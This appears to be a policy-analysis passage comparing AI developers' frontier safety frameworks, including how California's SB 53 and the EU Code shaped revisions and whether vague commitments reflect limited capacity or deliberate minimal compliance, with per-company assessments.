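Version 2 of Meta's framework is clearer about who decides and how Meta tests. It also drops the oddest feature of the old text, which made the weapons thresholds depend on whether Meta's model was the only one that could help. It seems weaker on stopping, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought so too.

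The law may not have caused any of these changes. Meta launched its Muse Spark model on the same day as version 2 and may have rewritten the framework to suit the model. SB 53 also doesn't require companies to test models without safety measures, so Meta's improvement there goes beyond California's requirements.

xAI's framework of June 2026 is a simpler test of whether legal duty removes discretionary wording. It still provides that xAI "may" shut down a dangerous system. SB 53 had been in force for six months by then, and nothing in it stops a developer from promising that it may do something.

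OpenAI offers the best evidence of what the law adds, because it keeps its voluntary Preparedness Framework in force alongside the legally required Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI says the voluntary framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The legal document also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A year after OpenAI stopped counting manipulation among its most serious risks, it described tiers for it again because the EU's code includes it. The document's figures for severe harm also match those in California's law.

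The law therefore made OpenAI's framework more complete, and more exact where the statute supplied a number, but it had much less effect where OpenAI had to supply its own. Under the Code, tiers should be measurable, yet OpenAI still doesn't publish the test scores behind its biological tiers.

Anthropic also handles legal duties in separate documents, so that its Responsible Scaling Policy can focus on the worst risks rather than cover every obligation. The policy defines "catastrophic risk" in plain words, while the statutory definition, with its figures, is left to Anthropic's compliance frameworks.

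Separating the voluntary policy from the compliance document lets readers see what a company believes without wading through legal requirements. It also makes it unclear which promises the law can enforce. If only the compliance document counts as the framework under SB 53, a company could break a promise in its voluntary policy without risking a fine. It might then write a bolder voluntary policy, or move its most demanding promises out of the compliance document. No court has yet decided how the two kinds of document relate.

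### The companies that never published

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but in December METR counted the same twelve framework publishers as it had in March. Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had signed the Seoul commitments but were still missing from the count.

Mistral, which is based in France and signed the Code of Practice, may have given the AI Office a framework that the public hasn't seen. That would satisfy the Code, so the lack of a published framework doesn't show that Mistral has ignored its duty.

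California's law is the only one of these that already requires developers to publish their frameworks, and it mostly applies to companies that had already done so. Its revenue threshold excludes smaller developers, and companies that do no business in the state face little risk under it. The Seoul commitments covered more companies than California's law does.

### Whether duty produces detail or vagueness

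A legal duty to have a safety framework can push a developer to cover more subjects but make fewer exact promises. The developer must address every subject the law lists, so a company whose framework doesn't mention loss of control must add something about it. But once the company can be fined for breaking its own promises, each exact promise carries a legal risk.

Legal enforcement could give developers a reason to make their commitments vaguer. If SB 53 had applied in 2024, Anthropic's three-day delay and missing elicitation techniques might each have counted as a violation, and Anthropic could have faced a fine for each. Amazon's vaguer promise of "maximal capability evaluations" would have carried much less legal risk.

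There is little direct evidence so far that liability has had this effect. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in August 2025, before California enacted SB 53, although the company could see that regulation was coming. Anthropic removed its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, but gave its competitors' behaviour as the reason. A lawsuit over a promise to halt its main business would cost the company more than one over any other promise, so legal advice may have played some part, though nothing Anthropic has published suggests that it did.

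The evidence that legal requirements make frameworks more detailed is more direct but covers less. It comes from OpenAI's list of risks and its figures for severe harm, both of which the rules spelled out. A law probably produces precise wording only if it requires it. SB 53 requires a description and a promise to follow it, so the developer can choose the safest wording. The Code requires measurable tiers, and the AI Office could refuse a document that lacks them.

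SaferAI suggests that the current frameworks work better for a company's own learning than for outside accountability. Anthropic's early history fits this, since it wrote numbers into its framework, found that some didn't work, and replaced them. Fining a company for such mistakes would discourage it from trying exact rules. A regulator would do less damage if it distinguished an honest three-day delay from a skipped test.

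### Whether the two groups have drawn closer

The early publishers' and late adopters' commitments on when to stop have become more alike, mainly because the early publishers weakened theirs. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, which had been the firmest. Google DeepMind removed several exact clauses in 2025 and restored only some of that precision. The late adopters didn't take up what the early publishers had dropped, and Meta's promise to stop seems to have weakened too.

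Frameworks have also become more specific in some ways. Meta has named the people who can approve a model, and the laws now require the largest developers in both groups to cover a common list of subjects. Google DeepMind, an early publisher, still refers to an unnamed "governance function", so Meta, a late adopter, has overtaken it in specifying who makes decisions.

The early publishers still led in the Future of Life Institute's July grades, but it is uncertain how much the overall gap has changed because nobody has scored all the 2026 frameworks by one method. The laws may also create differences among the late adopters, since Meta, Microsoft and xAI have had to write for regulators, while California's law is unlikely to reach the smallest companies in the group.

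## Lack of capacity or minimal compliance by design

Imagine a framework with this sentence: "We will consult outside experts about our safeguards as appropriate." The company could consult nobody and still keep its promise. It might have written the sentence for any of four reasons:

- It has a capacity shortfall. It doesn't know which experts it needs, can't afford them, or is waiting for researchers to work out how to test the safeguards.
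- It has chosen minimal compliance by design. It could name the experts and set a date, but it prefers to promise as little as it can.
- It sincerely disagrees about the risk. It thinks others exaggerate the danger, or that its own models are too weak for the safeguards to matter yet.
- It is being legally cautious. It plans to consult experts every time, but its lawyers don't want one missed meeting to count as a broken promise.

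Of the four reasons, only a lack of capacity would prevent the company from writing a better sentence. The other three are choices, and several reasons can apply at once. Developers rarely publish the discussions behind a clause, so their motives must be inferred from what they wrote, what they did and what their competitors managed to write.

### What research on treaties suggests

Governments also make promises that nobody can easily enforce. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. More often, they fail to comply because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the means, or the necessary changes take time. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries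 that couldn't produce the figures without technical help.

Treaties can also start small and become stricter. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little more than cooperation on ozone research and policy. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set a target of halving the use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out completely by that date. If the Seoul commitments are a similar beginning, vague first frameworks are not very surprising, and the later versions matter more.

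However, ambiguity is a weaker excuse for AI developers than for governments. Treaties are often vague because governments with different aims had to agree on the wording, whereas an AI developer writes and interprets its own framework.

Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that governments sometimes follow the letter of a treaty and leave others to argue about its spirit, which is very close to minimal compliance by design. Because a trade agreement prohibited the United States from setting import quotas, for example, the Nixon administration's lawyers invented an arrangement in which Japanese steel producers "voluntarily" limited their sales.

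Another of their cases resembles that of a developer that keeps its test thresholds private. In the 1980s, the United States was developing a space-based missile defence while a treaty banned tests of certain components. A special legal unit conscientiously checked each proposed test against detailed internal rules. But the rules were secret, so the Soviet Union couldn't check them, and the United States would probably not have accepted the same assurance from the Soviets.

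In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that governments may keep their promises mainly because they promise so little. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after losing most of their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

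The equivalent of musical difficulty is depth, their term for how far a treaty makes a government depart from what it would have done anyway. They illustrate why depth matters with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. Each would gain by cheating on an agreement to lower them, until the other retaliated. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general point is that deeper promises need stronger enforcement.

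Publishing a framework required little of companies, so it is weak evidence of how much the twelve that did so would give up for safety. A promise to stop training a valuable model requires much more, and the Seoul commitments had no penalty for breaking it. Such promises should be rare, hedged or short-lived if Downs and colleagues are right. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted more than two years, but the company gave up little for it until a model came close to triggering a pause.

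Depth and specificity are different things. Amazon's account of its encryption is highly specific but not very deep, because Amazon encrypts its models anyway.

### How a company can drift into a minimal framework

Minimal compliance can arise without anyone planning it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because society expects them to. Such rules bring trust and money whether or not they improve the work. When the rules conflict with the work, organisations tend to separate the two by making their goals "ambiguous or vacuous", inspecting very little and letting staff solve problems informally.

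This happens most easily where outsiders can't judge the product. A customer can inspect a car but would find it much harder to tell whether a school has taught its graduates anything. A developer's safety work is more like schooling, because the public can't see which attacks its safeguards would have stopped.

*Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* predicts that organisations in the same field will look similar on paper and differ in practice. METR found provisions on safeguards, accountability and updates in all twelve frameworks, but the companies' test reports and internal controls vary widely. Staff in such organisations often believe in good faith that the formal rules are working. A company can therefore end up with a minimal framework without any executive deciding to promise little. Its staff may also do more than the framework requires.

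### Six questions that help to separate the explanations

| Question | Answer that suggests a capacity shortfall | Answer that suggests a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Does the missing clause need new science? | Yes, or rare expertise | No, someone only has to make a decision |
| Do richer developers write more specifically? | Yes | No |
| Does outside help close the gap? | Yes | No |
| Which way do revisions go? | The text becomes more specific as the company learns | The text becomes vaguer without explanation |
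| Is practice ahead of the text? | No, both are weak | Yes |
| What reason does the developer give? | An obstacle that explains why these particular clauses are vague | None, or one that doesn't fit the vague clauses |

These questions distinguish inability from choice better than they distinguish one choice from another. Looking at which clauses are vague helps with the second task. A company that sincerely disagrees about a risk would probably omit it but write clearly about the risks it considers real. A company that wants to promise little would probably be vaguest where a promise would constrain it most, such as on when to stop. A legally cautious company would probably hedge almost everything, including things it always does.

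Legal caution doesn't explain the main differences between developers. California's law doesn't cover Magic and may not cover Cohere, yet both have much vaguer frameworks than OpenAI and Anthropic, which it does cover. Other legal risks could matter more, such as shareholders suing a listed company over misleading statements. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA were listed when they wrote the frameworks that SaferAI scored, while Anthropic and OpenAI were not. This might help explain why Google DeepMind's score is closer to Meta's than to OpenAI's. But xAI and Cohere, which were also unlisted, scored 16% and 8%.

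### Whether richer developers write more specifically

The table uses the revised scores in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* to compare the four richest late adopters with four that have less money. All the scores are for versions of the frameworks from 2025 or earlier.

| Late adopters | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
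| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA | 18% | 14% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| G42, Magic, Naver and Cohere | 13% | 11% | 11% | 13% | 18% |
| Magic, Naver and Cohere only | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 12% |

The richer companies score higher in every column. Their lead over the other four is largest in risk treatment, which includes security and other safeguards that cost money, and only three points in governance. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if having more money helped companies score higher.

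But a lack of money can't explain why the richest late adopters score about 15 points lower than Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft are much larger than either company and could afford to hire people to write a better framework.

Eight companies are also too few to show that the five-point difference is more than chance. The eight scores can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and the first group leads by at least as much in 9 of them, or about 13%. Without G42, all four richer companies score above the other three, which would happen in only 1 of the 35 possible divisions. But G42 fits the pattern worst, so removing it is bound to make the result look stronger.

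The groups are also somewhat arbitrary. Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine and G42 is a large technology group in Abu Dhabi, so both have more resources than a start-up. xAI is well funded but young, and adding its 16% to the richer group would leave that group's average at 18%.

The difference between early publishers and late adopters is less likely to be chance, since only 3 of the 220 possible groups of three developers have a combined score as high as the three early publishers'. But its cause is unclear, because the developers also differ in size, age, country, legal exposure, how advanced their models are, and how many safety researchers they employ. Twelve cases are too few to separate this many influences.

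### Whether outside help closes the gap

G42 had help from SaferAI and scored 24%, compared with an average of 10% for Magic, Naver and Cohere. It leads those three by 26 points in governance, 15 in risk treatment, 9 in risk analysis and 8 in risk identification. An adviser can pass on governance knowledge fairly easily, because other industries already have good models. For example, G42 lists the four officers on its Frontier AI Governance Board, including its general counsel and head of technology risk. SaferAI gave G42 90% for having such a committee and gave no other developer more than 25%.

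The other small developers may therefore have lacked someone who knew what a good framework contains, which is cheaper to fix than a lack of money. But SaferAI was scoring a text it had helped to write. G42 may also have accepted the help because it already wanted to make more specific commitments, and there is no earlier draft to compare with the final version.

Outside advice doesn't guarantee a specific framework, because the company decides which suggestions to adopt. Amazon received feedback from METR while writing its framework and still scored only 18%.

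METR has also written an example draft called *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which gives companies with less advanced models a starting point. METR calls its drafts "illustrative only" and doesn't recommend them, so a company that copied one couldn't claim METR's approval. Copying a draft also wouldn't give a company the capacity to run tests or secure a data centre. But a company can less easily argue that it didn't know what to write, especially once the draft has been available for some time.

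A company with weak models has a good reason to postpone expensive tests, but it can still specify what would end the postponement, as Magic and G42 do. Such a condition imposes almost no burden while the models are weak, so disagreement about when to test can't fully explain why Naver and Cohere have no similar condition.

### Which gaps need new science

SaferAI suggests that the gaps in governance may exist because developers haven't adopted good practices that are already available, and the gaps in risk analysis because the methods may not have been developed yet. The peer ceilings are consistent with this interpretation.

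The individual governance criteria support it too. A company can give a committee authority over releases, or have its auditors check whether staff followed the framework, without any new science. SaferAI gave Microsoft 75% for naming the people responsible for risks, OpenAI 90% for its advisory group, and Naver 90% for the role of its board. The other companies could write similar clauses once they had made the decisions.

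The interpretation works less well for risk analysis, which mixes scientific problems with simple decisions. SaferAI's glossary gives an example of a numerical risk tolerance: less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. A developer could simply decide to adopt that tolerance, but it would struggle to estimate whether a particular model met it, because nobody has a reliable scientific method for calculating the probability.

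Almost all developers also scored 0% for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept, although any of them could hold a public consultation. When even the highest score on a criterion is low, this shows only that no developer has written a good clause for it, possibly because all twelve preferred not to. For example, none promises not to interfere with outside reviewers' findings, although making that promise requires no research.

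Missing science is a more convincing explanation for weak protections against losing control of a model. The median score for these measures is 6%, and the highest is OpenAI's 30%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ many of the people working on this problem, yet they mostly describe research they intend to do, so late adopters can hardly be expected to have solved it.

### Good practice or cheap promises

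SaferAI also found that developers outside its "frontier five" (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have the highest score on 16 of its 65 criteria. It mentions two possibilities without choosing between them: the leading companies could learn from these developers, or a company with weaker models may be more willing to make ambitious promises because it doesn't expect to have to keep them soon.

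One way to tell a lack of capacity from deliberate minimal compliance is to check whether a promise requires money or effort now. Amazon scores highest on measures against theft, and it has to pay for its encryption and access controls every day. NVIDIA scores highest on emergency procedures, partly because it commits to regular safety drills. G42 scores highest on external audits, which it promises every year however weak its models are. If these companies keep their promises, others could copy them as good practice.

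G42 promises security against state-backed thieves only at its higher capability levels, so the promise may require nothing of the company for years. Anthropic's 2025 framework gave no security standard for its own next level, which Anthropic could expect to reach much sooner. Both companies faced the same scientific uncertainty, but G42 risked less by putting a standard in writing.

The 16 criteria therefore probably include both good practice and promises that are easy to make. Either way, the developers that wrote the leading clauses had the expertise to do so, which makes it harder for larger companies to blame a lack of capacity for not having similar ones.

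### How much the developers' own reasons explain

Companies are unlikely to announce that they want to promise as little as possible, or that their lawyers weakened the text. The reasons they publish are nearly always immature science or honest disagreement, so published reasons can support those two explanations much more easily than the others. They are still useful if readers check whether each reason fits the vague clauses.

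METR reports that Microsoft attributes its qualitative thresholds to the "nascent and evolving understanding" of how to assess AI risk. This explains the thresholds well, but not Microsoft's promise to involve outside experts "as appropriate", since the company could have set a minimum level of involvement without knowing which tests the experts would run. It also doesn't explain Microsoft's score of 7% for risk identification, since the company could at least have given its reasons for leaving some risks out.

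Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models copying themselves, because it considers the research immature. G42 also notes that there is "less prior research" on the risks of AI tools for designing biological molecules, but it concludes that developing safeguards for them is still critical. Cohere's exclusions therefore reflect its own view of what a framework should cover, since thin evidence doesn't force a company to leave out a risk.

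That view seems sincere, because Cohere is more thorough about the harms it does cover. It rates them by likelihood and severity, and SaferAI gave Cohere the highest score of any developer for setting priorities this way. A company that wanted to write as little as possible would have had no reason to do this.

Magic calls its danger levels illustrative and promises to work with experts on detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models. Needing that help is an ordinary reason for a small company to leave a gap, and Magic has said when it will fill it. Meta hopes that publishing its approach will encourage research on measuring risks and benefits. The need for that research explains why Meta's thresholds lack numbers, but not why Meta hasn't committed to the number of attempts and tokens its testers already use.

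xAI and NVIDIA have explained much less. xAI gave no reason for weakening its promises in August 2025, and NVIDIA gave none for having no capability thresholds.

### The nine late adopters

The table gives the most likely explanation for each late adopter's vague or missing clauses. The confidence level applies to the explanation as a whole, and none of these judgements is certain enough to establish what executives intended.

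| Developer | Likely explanation | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Sincere disagreement about which risks matter | It gives a reason for excluding risks and carefully ranks the ones it covers | It is just as vague about who decides, which has nothing to do with the risks | Moderate |
| Naver | Capacity shortfall, mainly in expertise | It is clear about its board and test dates but has no thresholds or elicitation methods | It could have listed ordinary security controls | Low |
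| Magic | Capacity shortfall, with models too weak for full testing | It sets a condition for starting full tests and promises to develop them with experts | Its governance section is thin, although better wording would cost little | Moderate |
| G42 | Capacity shortfall, partly closed by outside help | It scores far above Magic, Naver and Cohere | SaferAI helped write the text it scored, and G42 may have been more willing from the start | Low |
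| NVIDIA | Sincere disagreement about how to manage AI risk | It has a detailed method for scoring product risks, and safety drills | It lists weapons and cyberattacks as risks but sets no thresholds for them | Low |
| Amazon | Minimal compliance by design, possibly with legal caution | Its 2026 tests were far more detailed than its promise of "maximal" evaluation | Its 2025 tests were weaker, so it may have been learning how to test | Moderate |
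| Microsoft | Missing science for thresholds, minimal compliance elsewhere | It is exact about internal responsibilities but leaves outside review to its own discretion | It committed to testing every six months, which a company avoiding obligations might not do | Moderate |
| Meta | Minimal compliance by design | It tests much more thoroughly than it promises, and its promise to stop became weaker | It describes threats in more detail than most, and its new version names who decides | Moderate |
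| xAI | Minimal compliance by design | It replaced firm promises with "may" and didn't explain why | It set numerical limits and published a detailed account of how an attacker might use a model | Fairly high |

The case against xAI is the strongest because its revisions made the passages involving outsiders vaguer, it gave no reason for the changes, and the promises it weakened could have been kept without new science. The timing also looks bad. According to SaferAI, which cites AI Lab Watch, the hacking abilities of Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds in xAI's February draft, and xAI dropped those thresholds a month later. It may have decided that they were badly chosen, but it didn't say so.

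Even so, xAI seems capable of writing a detailed framework. Its framework lists five steps someone would need to take to make a biological or chemical weapon with AI's help, and SaferAI calls this the leading practice among the twelve. It also promises to protect employees who report violations. These passages count against the idea that xAI wanted to write as little as possible, but they make a lack of capacity even less likely.

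Meta and Amazon are harder to judge because a gap between practice and text can develop unintentionally, as a testing team may improve its methods faster than the company revises its framework. But Meta was already testing a version of its model without safety training when it issued version 2 in April 2026, so it could have made that practice a firm requirement. The case that the gap is deliberate is weaker for Amazon, because its best tests came after its framework and a later version might still include them.

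Naver's low score is less informative than which clauses its framework states clearly and which it omits. The framework specifies what a board can simply decide and leaves out most of what would require specialists. If Naver had only wanted to avoid obligations, it probably would not have given its board the final decision. Outside help might improve the framework considerably, and would also be a good test of whether a lack of capacity explains the gaps.

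### The early publishers' vague clauses

Some of the early publishers' clauses fare worse on the same questions. Google DeepMind's framework no longer names the company's review councils, as an earlier version did, so minimal compliance by design is the most likely explanation. SaferAI gave the company 10% for describing its governance, while Naver and Amazon each got 75%.

Google DeepMind has a better reason for being vague about models that might undermine human control. It describes its levels for this risk as exploratory, so it doesn't specify how much risk it would accept. No other developer has a convincing standard either, which suggests the science needed to set one is missing.

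OpenAI clearly chose not to publish the test scores behind its thresholds. It may want to avoid legal trouble, keep its freedom to change the scores, or prevent people from training models to stay just below them. Nothing it has published shows which of these matters most. OpenAI also hadn't written its standard for Critical models when Astra arrived, which is more like the time lag that Chayes and Chayes describe. But OpenAI had more than a year to write it and knew better than any outsider how fast its models were improving.

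Anthropic attributed its lack of a cyber threshold in 2025 to immature science, but four late adopters had each written one, so it was possible to do so. Anthropic may have preferred no threshold to a poor one. That reason becomes less convincing with each revision that omits a threshold, and version 3.4 of its framework (July 2026) still does.
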